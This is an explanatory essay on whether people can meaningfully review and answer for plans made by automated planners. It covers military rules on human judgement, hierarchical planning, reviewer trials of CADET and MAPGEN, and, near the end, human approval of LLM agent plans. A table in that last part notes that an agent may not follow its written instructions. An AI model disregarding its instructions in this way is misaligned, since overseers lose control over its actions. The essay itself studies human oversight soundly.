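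The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on human judgement and automation. It replaced a 2012 version and covers weapons, not planning software. Designers must build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. Each weapon must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

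The directive therefore puts a duty on designers as well as on the person who gives the order. If a county adopted the same principle, a planning system that left its coordinator no time or information to judge a plan would violate it before she approved any plan.

This wording may already be out of date. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the department had last updated the directive in January 2023. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update it again and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether he met it. In the memorandum, the White House also holds commanders at every level "responsible and accountable", but only for obligations on privacy and civil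 liberties, so this doesn't settle who answers for a bad plan.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which would set requirements for human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft defence bill for 2027, which would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Neither text was law as of June 2026.

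Allied rules use other terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives "appropriate human oversight" as Britain's term and "clear human responsibility" as NATO's. A commander could arguably satisfy a rule requiring judgement with one careful decision before an operation starts, while "oversight" suggests that she keeps watching it. None of these phrases specifies how much time or information she must have.

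### Blame without the means to judge

This gap worries people who think a human approver may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light went out when the system signalled a valve to close. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open.

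The coordinator could be in a similar position. If the boat plan reaches her at minute 15 and the first boats are due to leave at minute 20, she has at most five minutes to review it. She might read the times, see no warnings and approve. The log would show her name beside the decision, but not the condition missing from the method. An officer who spent 30 minutes reviewing one of CADET's 500-action plans would have 3.6 seconds for each action. The officer could go straight to the violations that CADET highlighted, but CADET would not highlight a fault it had missed.

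More detailed permissions could make matters worse. If the coordinator approves four phases separately, the log will have four approvals under her name, and each will look like a considered decision even if she was only keeping up with the program.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that critics look for human judgement in the wrong place. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that people exercise accountable judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. On this view, the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous supervision, which soldiers don't have over many conventional weapons either. Nobody steers an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, but we still hold the officer who ordered the shot accountable.

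This fits plans well, because approval normally comes before execution. The coordinator can answer for launching the boats without watching each one cross. But the reply holds only if she could judge the plan when she approved it, and the blame objection is strongest when she could not. An artillery officer usually has a good idea of what a shell will do, but someone who has just received a 500-action plan may not know what is in it.

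Tate's levels suggest a more practical answer, fitting each approval to what a person can review. The coordinator could let the planner go only as far as vehicles, places and staff. She would then have perhaps ten lines to read, and might well notice that the boats go to the rowing club but the staff go to the school. This review takes time while the river rises, and it can't catch everything. For example, the police unit's double booking shows up only once the plan has times.

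Others would object that excusing the approver removes the last person with a reason to say no. If the coordinator can always blame the program, she has less reason to ask who will meet the boats. This is a good argument for holding her accountable for relying on the planner, but only if refusing was a real option. In O-Plan, the task assigner could refuse by withholding permission to execute, but that is of little use to a coordinator who has no other plan and 300 people waiting.

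Accountability also need not mean blame. The coordinator may owe the town an explanation and a promise that somebody will add the missing condition, without deserving punishment. But organisations often confuse the two, and an approver who expects punishment has a reason to hide what she didn't check.

Both sides could probably agree that blame should depend on whether she had the time, information and power to act differently. If the program had shown her the mismatch at minute 5 and she launched anyway, most people would hold her responsible for the locked door. If nothing on her screen revealed it and she had five minutes, the case against the method's author and the county is stronger. An inquiry could tell these cases apart from a log of when the plan reached her, which branches she opened and when she approved it, but not from one with only her name and the word "approved".

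## Why should a hierarchy make a plan easier to check, and when does that reasoning fail?

The main argument for hierarchical plans is that a reviewer can read a few high-level choices in terms she knows from her job and open only the branches she doubts, probably leaving most of them closed. In *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, Tate claims that HTN planning "provides an intelligible framework" for people and programs that plan together. Procedures come in chunks of typically 5 to 8 actions, which he calls a human scale, and the user keeps a high-level overview while the program establishes that a feasible plan exists.

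To estimate how much reading this could save, suppose every compound task breaks into five subtasks and the plan has four layers of decomposition.

| Layer | Decomposition choices | Entries they produce | Actions under each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 tasks | 625 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 tasks | 125 |
| 3 | 25 | 125 tasks | 25 |
| 4 | 125 | 625 actions | 5 |
| Total | 156 | 780 | |

The top two layers hold 6 of the 156 choices, under 4%, and all 625 actions descend from them. If the reviewer rejects a choice in the second layer, she needn't read the 125 actions below it. If she doubts one of the 25 tasks that the second layer produces and opens everything under it, she reads six more choices, 12 in total, or about 8%. The top two layers hold a smaller share of the choices when each task has more subtasks. With eight subtasks per task, the plan has 4,096 actions and 585 choices, and the top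 two layers hold nine of those choices, about 1.5%.

The tree reduces the reviewer's reading only because she skips parts of it. The full tree has 780 entries below the top task and the plain list has 625, so a reviewer who reads everything reads a quarter more with the tree. Leaving 144 choices unread is reasonable only if several conditions hold for the plan and the model behind it.

### Outlines that nobody can work out in detail

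A reviewer who approves an outline assumes that somebody can work it out in detail. Bacchus and Yang (1991) formalized this assumption in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has this property if, for every problem that has a detailed solution, a planner can turn every outline that solves the problem into a detailed solution without changing the outline.

They studied hierarchies in the style of ABSTRIPS, an early planner that ignored some conditions while finding an outline, then inserted actions to satisfy them. HTN planners replace tasks with more detailed ones instead of inserting actions between them, but their outlines can fail in the same way. Suppose the outline of the evacuation requires only that the bridge is open and an escort is free, so "Transport by bus" passes. The detailed plan must also respect the bridge's weight limit, which engineers have just lowered below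 the weight of a loaded bus. The bus outline now has no valid detailed version, although the boats would still work. If the coordinator has already approved the buses, the planner can either ask her again or switch to boats under the approval she gave for buses.

When outlines only leave out details, every working detailed plan has a working outline, so the coordinator can stop looking if no outline works. But a working outline doesn't establish that a detailed plan exists. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), a paper on a widely used planner, notes that the downward refinement property, which means that any working outline of a solvable problem can be filled in, "can rarely be guaranteed in actual planning domains".

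In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang studied how search time depends on *p*, the probability that a planner can refine an outline to the next level. They found that search takes longest when *p* is neither very low nor very high. When *p* is very low, bad outlines fail early, and when it is high, few outlines fail. In between, many outlines fail, but only after the planner has done a lot of work on them.

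Their equations also bear on when to approve a plan. Suppose each outline has ten possible refinements and *p* is 0.5. Once the coordinator approves an outline, the chance that the planner can refine it to the last detail is just under 50%. Nearly all the risk lies in the first step below the approved level, because the planner cannot replace the outline she chose but can usually try another refinement further down. If she waits until the planner has shown that it can refine the outline by one more level, and lets it revise that level later, the chance rises to about 99.9%.

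That figure is optimistic because the model treats the ten refinements as independent, whereas in practice a weak bridge rules out every bus plan at once. Still, the figure suggests that a coordinator should have the planner work one level deeper than she intends to approve.

Researchers can prove that some hierarchies have the property that every high-level solution can be refined into a working low-level plan. Bacchus and Yang give a fast test for this property, although a hierarchy that fails the test may still have it. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), the designer writes a low-level program for each high-level action and a low-level formula for each high-level fact. If the two descriptions match closely enough, a planner can reason about the high-level actions and then carry them out at the low level. But many planning researchers still have to assume the property.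 *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) makes a version of it a condition for a useful high-level plan.

The problem mostly disappears when the planner finishes before the reviewer starts, because a detailed version that is valid in the planner's model then exists. It remains a risk when approval is staged, as when a warning order lets staff plan only as far as a concept. The Army's procedure allows for this risk. Kott and colleagues write that staff may generally assume a commander's outline to be feasible "on the surface". The staff then work out the details, partly to learn whether it really is. CADET's violations exposed faulty outlines, as one would expect in a field without the property.

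### What a task's name leaves out

In standard HTN planning, a task's name doesn't guarantee what its steps will achieve, as with the bus method that left 100 people behind. A reviewer who reads "Receive" and moves on is only assuming that people will end up registered and indoors. The same name can also expand into different steps. In CADET, the reactions to an enemy unit that are planned for an "advance" depend on whether its purpose is to seize an objective or to feint.

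Even when the author states a task's results, there are several proposed rules for when a method delivers them, which Bercher and colleagues survey. Under the weakest rule, each stated result must be an effect of at least one step in the method. Suppose "Receive" has the stated results "registered" and "indoors", and its method has three steps: staff bring people into the school, take them out to a tent in the yard, and register them there. This method passes, although it leaves everyone outside. A stricter rule, from the planning researcher Qiang Yang, requires that no later step undo the result, so it rejects the method. A reviewer who sees "indoors" beside a task needs to know which rule the author followed.

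A program can also work out what a task achieves when its author has not stated it. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* describes this information as "hidden" in the way the task breaks down. One kind of result is a fact that becomes true however the planner carries out the task. For Transport, buses end at the school and boats end at the landing place, so the only result common to both is that people have left town. Seeing this beside the task would give the coordinator a reason to ask where they get off. But the calculation can be slow. Even when every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, deciding whether a task always produces a given fact is as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution.

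Olz, Wierzba and colleagues, in *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, tested whether people understand compound tasks better when they see the tasks' inferred conditions and results. They gave 200 people with programming skills compound tasks in which a robot arm traces the letters L and U over a grid of nine positions, and asked them to mark the positions the arm would have visited. Half saw only the task names, and half also saw the inferred conditions and results. The median number of mistakes was 8 with names alone and 6 with the extra information (p = 0.03, one-sided), but the difference was not significant on any single question.

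The improvement is small, considering that participants could read the answers to the questions about the L directly from the extra information. About two-thirds reported trouble understanding or completing the task, and Olz and colleagues suspect their tutorial was too thin. The participants were also not planners reviewing plans in their own field. Such planners might benefit more from familiar names, or the names might lead them to assume the model contains more than it does.

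### Branches that affect each other

A reviewer who understands every task can still miss a conflict if she reads the branches separately. In the evacuation, Assemble and Transport are both sound alone, but they need the same police unit. The 625-action plan has 195,000 pairs of actions, and in about 80% of them (156,250), the two actions lie under different top-layer tasks. Someone who checks one top-level branch at a time compares none of these pairs. Most of them are unrelated, but the tree alone does not show which are related.

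Planners run into the same difficulty when the gaps in an outline interact. Bacchus and Yang give this as a second reason, besides outlines that cannot be refined, why a hierarchy may fail to make a problem easier. Suppose a planner has two gaps to fill, each needing four actions, with three options per action. If the gaps are independent, it searches at most 81 sequences for each, 162 in total. If they interact, it has to search for all eight actions together, up to 6,561 sequences.

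Some planners can catch part of the coupling between branches because they record which step supplies a condition for another. These records are called causal links. For example, the police might clear the jetty so that the boats can load. If lorries in a flood-defence branch could unload sandbags there between those two steps, the plan contains what Bercher and colleagues call a "causal threat". In their formalism, the plan is not a solution until the planner orders the unloading before the clearing or after the loading. A reviewer can leave this kind of conflict to the program, provided the author wrote down that loading needs a clear jetty.

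Kott and colleagues conclude that the computational problems of battle planning (choosing activities, scheduling, finding routes, and estimating losses and supplies) "do not lend themselves to a useful decomposition". They are not ruling out a task tree, since CADET itself builds one.

Branches of a hierarchical plan can still affect each other. A unit that arrives minutes after the enemy instead of minutes before may have to do quite different things. A detour to avoid detection changes the unit's arrival time and uses more fuel, which may add a resupply task that was not in the outline. An adversary makes these effects harder to plan for. CADET therefore expanded the plan by about 10 to 20 activities at a time, around 5% of the finished plan, and worked out times, routes and losses before expanding further. An officer who reads only "attack along the northern route" cannot judge whether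 the attack is possible, because that may depend on a fuel calculation in another branch.

Tate's design partly answers this objection. People work with an outer level of familiar tasks, while solvers and simulations at an inner level check feasibility and supply detailed constraints. His list of what makes planning intelligible includes analysing interactions as the plan grows. He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of experts under pressure, arguing that these experts solve problems much as hierarchical planners do. Those studies are evidence about how people make plans, which is a different task from checking a plan somebody else made.

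In both designs, the program tracks the coupling. Tate thinks a person needs to see an overview, while Kott and colleagues think the officer needs to see the whole plan, at least when resolving a violation. An overview is probably enough where branches share only a few things, as in the evacuation, provided its figures are calculated from the whole plan. Beside "Transport by bus", a program could show either 135 minutes, the time for Transport alone, or 195 minutes, the time including the buses' wait for the police. The second figure would let the coordinator see that the boats, at 170 minutes, are faster, even if she never learned why. In a battle, where almost any detail can change another, a short list of figures is unlikely to be enough.

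### Steps that nobody wrote down

Someone who reads closely only the parts of a plan they doubt can overlook a missing step, because an omission often gives them nothing to doubt. The hierarchy makes omissions easier to notice at the top of the tree, where the list of steps is short. If a plan to evacuate the town contained only Assemble and Transport, most emergency planners would ask who receives the people, and they could compare the list with a manual, as HICAP's users could.

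A hierarchy may make the lower levels of a plan harder to check. Under "Assemble", the police knock on doors and gather people in the square, but nobody goes back to the houses where no one answered. The coordinator is unlikely to open that branch, because "Assemble" sounds like a job the police know how to do. In a flat list, she would at least read the two police actions, though she might still not notice that the return visit is missing.

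An HTN planner will not add the missing step either, because it adds only the steps in its methods. Some versions of HTN planning let the planner insert other actions, but that would help only if the model contained a condition that the missing step satisfies, such as "every house is empty". An author who thought of that condition would probably have written the step too.

### Faults in the methods

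With the hierarchy, one kind of checking takes much less work. If the 156 choices in the large plan draw on only 30 methods, somebody who checks those 30 has checked the method behind every choice. The coordinator doesn't have to do this herself, but she depends on someone having done it. Olz and colleagues note that it can be hard to verify that a compound task works as its author intended.

In CADET, one wrong prediction about the enemy can affect much of the plan. A stored rule may add a likely enemy reaction to a friendly action, and another rule may add a counteraction, after which the chain stops. When a unit passes through friendly lines, for example, the program predicts fire from any enemy artillery in range and assigns units to find that artillery and fire back. The commander's outline does not include these predicted reactions. Kott and colleagues concede that a predicted reaction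 may leave the enemy so exposed that an intelligent opponent would avoid it, in which case "a large portion of the plan becomes erroneous".

In the evacuation, a wrong assumption in a low-level method can change which high-level option is better. The boat method assumes 20 seats per boat. If each boat can safely carry only 15 people, three trips move 225, and the last 75 need a fourth trip. They arrive at minute 230 instead of 170, which is 35 minutes after the buses would have finished. The coordinator chose the boats because they seemed faster, and opening the Transport branch would not have revealed the error, because the planner calculated every sailing time there from the same 20 seats.

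## What happened when people reviewed these plans?

The evaluations of CADET, HICAP and MAPGEN graded finished plans, ran them through a simulator, or recorded what operators did with the program. They show what experienced people read, changed and let through. None of them put a known fault into a plan, showed the plan to some reviewers as a tree and to others as a list, and counted how many in each group found it. The fault could be, for example, that the boat method assumes 20 seats when only 15 are safe.

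### Nine officers grade CADET's plans

Before the trials, CADET's developers interviewed experienced military planners, who disagreed about whether such a tool would be useful. Some considered tactical planning an art and dismissed any attempt to automate part of it. Others thought a tool would mainly help novices, or worried that the enemy could predict a computer's plans.

Kott and colleagues tested these opinions with five scenarios from recent US Army exercises. All five were attacks by a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, but they differed in terrain, the forces on each side and the commander's intended manoeuvre. In each exercise, staff had written a detailed plan by hand from the commander's outline. The researchers found these outlines and plans, and ran the outlines through CADET without adapting its stored procedures to the scenarios. A retired Army officer, standing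 in for a user, then reviewed CADET's plans and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3% of the entries in each.

Each plan was a synchronization matrix, the Army's usual planning table, with time periods as columns and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics as rows. In case judges were biased for or against computers, the researchers prepared each plan in two styles. They standardised the terms and corrected the spelling in a copy of each staff plan to make it look computer-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to a copy of each CADET plan to make it look handmade. The resulting 20 packages each contained the commander's sketch and statement, one matrix and a questionnaire.

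Nine officers, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages without knowing how the plans were made. The researchers assigned the packages at random but never gave a judge two from the same scenario. The judges gave each plan one score from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness and thoroughness, with 5 meaning typical of current practice. They also compared each plan with the plans they usually saw.

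Ground, Kott and Budd report in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* that CADET's plans scored an average of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. CADET did better in two scenarios, worse in two and equally well in one.

| Who made the plan | Style the judges saw | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Handmade (original) | 3.9 |
| Staff | Computer-made (disguise) | 5.0 |
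| CADET, lightly edited | Computer-made (original) | 4.4 |
| CADET, lightly edited | Handmade (disguise) | about 4.0 |

Kott and colleagues report the two overall averages, the averages for the undisguised plans, and a range of 3.9 to 5.0 across the four versions. The table's figures for the disguised plans follow from these. CADET's undisguised plans averaged 4.4 and its overall average was 4.2, so its disguised plans must have averaged less than 4.2. The 5.0 must therefore be the average for the disguised staff plans. The figure of 4.0 for CADET's disguised plans is based on the assumption that the judges reviewed both versions of its plans equally often.

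Standard terms and correct spelling seem to have raised the staffs' grades by 1.1 points, far more than the 0.2-point difference between the staffs and CADET. But each average comes from about nine reviews, so the 1.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the officers' grades for correctness depended partly on wording and spelling.

Kott and colleagues call the difference between CADET and the staffs statistically insignificant and conclude that CADET saves time "without loss of quality". That conclusion is too strong for so few reviews. Nine judges each reviewed four packages, giving 36 reviews, or about 18 for each side. With a standard deviation of 2, the results are compatible with CADET's plans being anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the staffs' to 1.1 points better.

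The grades are also weak evidence about errors, because the judges had no answer key and gave overall marks instead of listing faults. They often disagreed sharply about the same plan. Some strongly disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices, apparently because they assumed staff officers had wasted hours on the detail. The light editing is just as hard to interpret. The retired officer changed 2 to 3% of the entries, or 10 to 15 in a plan with 500, and he may have left the rest alone because they were sound or because he missed errors in them.

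### How much time did CADET save?

CADET took less than two minutes to produce each plan, and the review took about 20 minutes, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours. Nobody had recorded how long the staffs took, but people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises estimated four to five officers working for three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. Measured in person-hours, CADET was therefore about 40 times faster, with a range of 30 to 50 times. Kott and colleagues describe the difference as "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be close to 100 times.

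The 0.4 hours do not include the time to enter the commander's outline, because the developers expected future headquarters to receive it in digital form. If one person needed an hour to enter it, the ratio would fall to about 11.

The hours the staffs spent planning may also have helped them understand their plans. Ground and colleagues quote the Army's operations manual, according to which detailed war-gaming, planning and rehearsals help people reach a common understanding of a plan. An officer who has reviewed a finished plan for 20 minutes may not know why the reserve is where it is, while officers who have argued over the plan for four hours probably do. The judges' grades would not show this difference.

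### Eight officers use the tool themselves

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a second trial, a three-day experiment in which eight majors and lieutenant colonels worked with CADET directly. They had 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. The US Army's Battle Command Battle Lab at Fort Leavenworth linked CADET to a program for sketching a commander's outline and another for writing the accompanying statement.

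The officers trained for four hours on the first day, mostly on workarounds such as how to pass files between the programs and avoid crashes. The researchers then divided them into two groups of four with similar skills. On the second day, one group planned an operation by hand while the other used the software. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and planned a slightly different operation. Each group had no time limit and had to produce three outlines and a detailed matrix for the one it thought best.

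The later paper by Kott and colleagues describes two teams of eight officers and doesn't mention a swap. The 2002 account is more detailed and was written closer to the event, and its first author worked at the laboratory that ran the experiment, so there were probably eight officers in all.

The officers who used the software edited about 10 to 15% of the matrix entries. Their plans and the handmade ones had roughly the same estimated mission length and friendly losses. Rasch and colleagues judged that the software could shorten the detailed analysis by several hours, although entering the outline might take as long as drawing it by hand. They claim no statistical validity, because there were only two rounds and they could not control for personalities. The swap also meant that one group used the software the day after its training and the other a day later.

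Similar estimates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. According to Ground and colleagues, CADET's developers started with a published formula for battle losses, found that its results were not what users expected, and adjusted it with panels of officers. When other officers later found CADET's losses plausible, this partly confirmed the adjustment, but it doesn't show that a real battle would produce those losses.

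Rasch and colleagues interpret the editing rate as a sign that the officers agreed with the "overwhelming majority" of the plan, but they also report that the officers had difficulty understanding the matrix. People who struggle to read a table are likely to change little of it, so the rate could reflect agreement or confusion. The editing rate was also about five times that in the first trial. Four officers discussing a plan may find more to change than one working alone, and these four had to submit the result as their own work. Nobody recorded which edits corrected mistakes and which reflected taste.

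The experiment was also meant to test whether such tools would make officers plan by the book. Rasch and colleagues say that it dispelled this concern, mainly because the officers drew their outlines freehand and the software put no limits on them. Observers noticed no problem during two days of planning, but nobody played the enemy and tried to predict the plans, and nobody measured how varied they were.

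The officers asked for changes in the detailed matrix to update the sketch and statement automatically, which the software could not do. In the flood evacuation, a staff member might replace the bus movements with boat movements in the detailed table but leave buses in the outline. A coordinator who read only the outline would then approve a plan that nobody was going to carry out. A hierarchical plan saves reviewers reading only if its upper levels stay accurate when someone edits the details.

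### Why the matrix was hard to read

Officers had trouble with CADET's matrices even though they had used the format for years. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix is shorthand that reminds the people who made the plan of their thinking but does not explain it to others. CADET's matrices were also unusually large, and users got lost in them. Rasch and colleagues thought such a system needed an animation of the plan.

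Another remedy is to show only the top layers of the hierarchy and let the reader open the rest. Kott and colleagues suggest something similar, that a smaller, less detailed matrix might earn better grades, but they don't report testing it. CADET built its plans by breaking tasks down, but the officers mostly read them as a table, where they could click on an entry to see related items such as the unit and its location. The developers had kept the screens minimal because they expected to put CADET inside a larger system. So we can't learn much from either trial about how well officers would have checked a task tree.

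CADET paused after every ten or so new tasks to give the officers a chance to follow the task breakdown, but they soon stopped using the pauses. Following a plan of 500 actions would have taken up to about 50 pauses, which probably explains why they stopped.

This is some evidence that people will not review a plan step by step once they trust the program, but it is weaker evidence about hierarchies in general because of how CADET chose its steps. The program repeatedly expanded the most important or most tightly constrained task in the whole plan until it had about ten new tasks, so one batch could contain pieces of several branches. In the evacuation, a single stop might show a police escort, a delivery of life jackets and the opening of the school. That order suits the scheduling, but it gives a reviewer no complete branch to judge.

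The officers' confidence after a few stops also did not show that CADET was right. They could compare its conclusions with their own experience, but no battle followed that might have proved either wrong.

The officers' experience had gaps too. Ground and colleagues describe officers who planned to keep an area under constant watch with drones but discounted the time each drone spends being refuelled and serviced. Suppose the coordinator wants a drone over the bridge at all times. Each drone takes 20 minutes to get there, watches for 60, flies back in 20, and then spends 80 minutes on the ground. A cycle takes 180 minutes and gives 60 minutes of watching, so she needs three drones. A planner who forgets the time on the ground counts a cycle of 100 minutes and thinks two drones are enough.

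A program that knows the servicing time gets the number right every time, but a reviewer who reads only "keep the bridge under watch" has no reason to object to a wrong one. Ground and colleagues list other common errors in manual planning, such as leaving units idle, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving a unit too much to do. The list is based on the developers' experience and doesn't include counts. It does suggest that a program should check quantities and leave people to check what its model omits.

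### MAPGEN and the daily approval meeting

The Mars rover teams reviewed plans under much more pressure than the officers did, because the rovers were going to carry out their plans. They made a new plan for each rover every Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. They had 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground, from analysing the latest data to sending commands. Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. A staff member, the Tactical Activity Planner, then used MAPGEN to fit in as many observations as the rover's power supply and safety rules allowed.

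The planner then defended the plan at the approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. According to Bresina and colleagues, operators in early tests found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse in the time they had. They preferred to select a few observations, have MAPGEN add them to the plan, look at the result, and repeat.

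Plans built this way were similar to the ones MAPGEN could produce all at once, but the operator had seen each group of observations go in and could say why it was there. This fits Kott and colleagues' suggestion about the matrix, and the evidence comes from people who used the tool for their daily work. It also means that a plan's layout is only part of what makes it reviewable, since operators found a plan easier to defend when they had taken part in making it, even if the plan itself was nearly the same.

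The rover planners kept working in small steps, while CADET's users soon stopped. One likely reason is that the rover planners had to answer questions about the plan the same day. Another is that they chose the observations in each step themselves, so each step corresponded to something they wanted to achieve, whereas CADET's program chose the tasks in each batch.

MAPGEN's plans had some hierarchy because the program expanded each observation into smaller activities. Planners could largely work with the observations and leave the smaller activities to the program, which modestly supports reviewing plans at a high level. But the operators preferred to build the plan gradually, and Bresina and colleagues do not compare plans with and without this expansion.

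### Explanations with hundreds of lines

MAPGEN could also show why a request was impossible by listing a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together, meaning that removing any one of them removes the conflict. In the evacuation, the list might be "the boats leave at minute 20", "the life jackets arrive at minute 30" and "nobody boards without a life jacket".

The rover planners found these lists useful when they entered the day's timing rules in a separate editor, which dealt only with top-level activities. When they were building the plan itself, a list could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it, to look for bugs in the program. The lists got this long because MAPGEN had to include everything that contributed to the conflict. If an observation's duration mattered, the list included all the smaller activities that determined it. It also included the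 program's decisions about which of two activities should go first, and chains of these decisions could extend through large parts of the plan.

Here the same planners used short explanations of top-level activities and ignored long ones that went down to the details. This is closer to a comparison of levels than anything in the CADET trials, but it is an imperfect comparison because the planners were doing different tasks in the two cases and the explanations differed in length as well as level.

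The developers used the hierarchy to shorten the lists. They first replaced all the smaller activities that determined an observation's length with a single line giving the length. They then merged chains of such lengths and daily timing rules, which the planner should already know, into single lines. On examples from the mission, these two steps shortened the lists by a factor of about ten. The developers also wanted to let the planner open any line to see what was behind it, because a summary line might itself be confusing. This research followed the system's introduction, and Bresina and colleagues give no results from planners who used the shorter lists.

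People at the approval meeting could also judge things that MAPGEN could not represent. A scientist could specify that an instrument reading had to happen between 10:00 and 15:00, but not that noon was best. She could require three images of the sky at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but not say that she wanted them as far apart as possible. A plan with the reading at 10:00 and the images 30 minutes apart would satisfy every rule. According to Bresina and colleagues, the fully automatic plans were often worse in ways like this. The staff noticed shortcomings that no check against the model would have found, but they were scientists looking at their own observations, and an outside reviewer might have seen nothing wrong.

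Operators also wanted to mark parts of a plan that the program must not change, and to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule. MAPGEN did not allow rule-breaking plans because it kept its plan free of conflicts at all times. Its developers designed a way to turn rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it. CADET's officers could view a complete plan with its violations highlighted, which MAPGEN's rover planners could not do.

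*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that the teams were still using MAPGEN more than two years into the mission. Lessons from MAPGEN also influenced M-SLICE, a new ground system planned for the Mars Science Laboratory mission. This long use shows that the review process was workable for trained staff who met every day. The 2005 account gives no figures for how many plans staff sent back at the meetings, or how many errors they caught or missed.

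### When the program's suggestion is poor

Experiments on flight planning come closer to measuring whether people catch a program's mistakes. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, start from the problem that a planning tool's model of the world is often incomplete, so the tool may do badly in situations its designers didn't anticipate. They call this weakness brittleness. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, expect brittleness in any planning program for a complex real-world task, whichever technology it uses.

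Layton and colleagues studied 30 pilots who used a program called the Flight Planning Testbed to plan route changes. Some planners accepted a poor route because the program had suggested it. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The researchers examined when a program's suggestions change people's planning, whether they improve or worsen it, and how they change people's thinking.

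The participants did this kind of work for a living, so inexperience probably doesn't explain why they accepted a bad route. The experiments suggest that reviewers may consider fewer alternatives once a program has proposed a plan. If the evacuation program starts by showing a complete boat plan, the coordinator may never work out how long the buses would take, even though she would have thought of buses first if she had planned alone.

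A flight route has no task tree, so the experiments measure the influence of a suggestion, not of a hierarchy. A tree could help by showing "Transport (method: by boat)" as a choice that somebody could have made differently. It could also make the choice look settled, because all the tasks below it depend on using boats. A list of alternative decompositions, like the Strategy Development Assistant's, should reduce this problem.

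Researchers studying delegation in the style of Miller's Playbook used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person directs a team of robots, to compare ways of controlling the robots. The results can show whether people do better when they can choose how much to delegate, but not how well they review a plan before it is carried out. A RoboFlag player sees within minutes that a play was a bad choice and can call another, whereas a coordinator who approves an evacuation plan has to find the fault before anything has gone wrong. Skill at one task may not carry over to the other.

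The letter-tracing test by Olz and colleagues comes closest to studying how well people understand compound tasks. Both groups worked with the same compound tasks, but only one was also given the tasks' conditions and results, so the small improvement came from that added information. Neither group worked from a plain list of actions, and none of the tasks contained a fault to find.

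## What does this suggest for people who oversee AI agents?

Nobody who tested CADET, HICAP or MAPGEN planted a fault in a plan and counted the reviewers who found it. Researchers have since come closer to this with AI agents. An agent here means a language model (a program that generates text) that can act through tools such as a web browser, a payment form or a command line. The experiments show how well people review an agent's plans and actions, so they help us judge which ideas from the older planners are worth carrying over.

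### How an agent writes and follows a plan

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype in which an orchestrator program directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. When the user types a task, the orchestrator asks a question if the task is unclear and otherwise returns a numbered list of steps in ordinary English. Each step has a title, some detail and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for a different plan or accept this one, and execution starts only when she accepts.

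The orchestrator then works through the list. In each round, the language model decides whether the current step is complete, whether the plan has to change, and which agent should do what next. If it decides on a change, it drafts a new plan, which the user must also approve. Within a step, each agent picks its own clicks and commands.

If the flood coordinator asked such an agent to organise the evacuation, it might return "reserve the boats", "tell residents where to gather" and "arrange reception at the rowing club". This list resembles the top of an HTN task tree but works differently.

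| | HTN planner | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the steps come from | Methods that people wrote in advance | Text that the model writes for each task, sometimes with a saved plan as a guide |
| Whether the plan binds execution | The plan lists the actions themselves | The plan guides the model, which picks actions as it goes |
| Whether a change carries through | Through the conditions and constraints that the author stated | Only if the model rewrites the other steps |
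| What limits authority | Permissions in the surrounding software, if somebody built them | Software limits on tools, plus written instructions that the model may not follow |

An agent that writes new steps could propose plans that the county's HTN model has no method for, such as taking some people by bus and the rest by boat. But the coordinator would be the first person to check those steps, in the middle of a flood, whereas the county could have reviewed a stored method months before.

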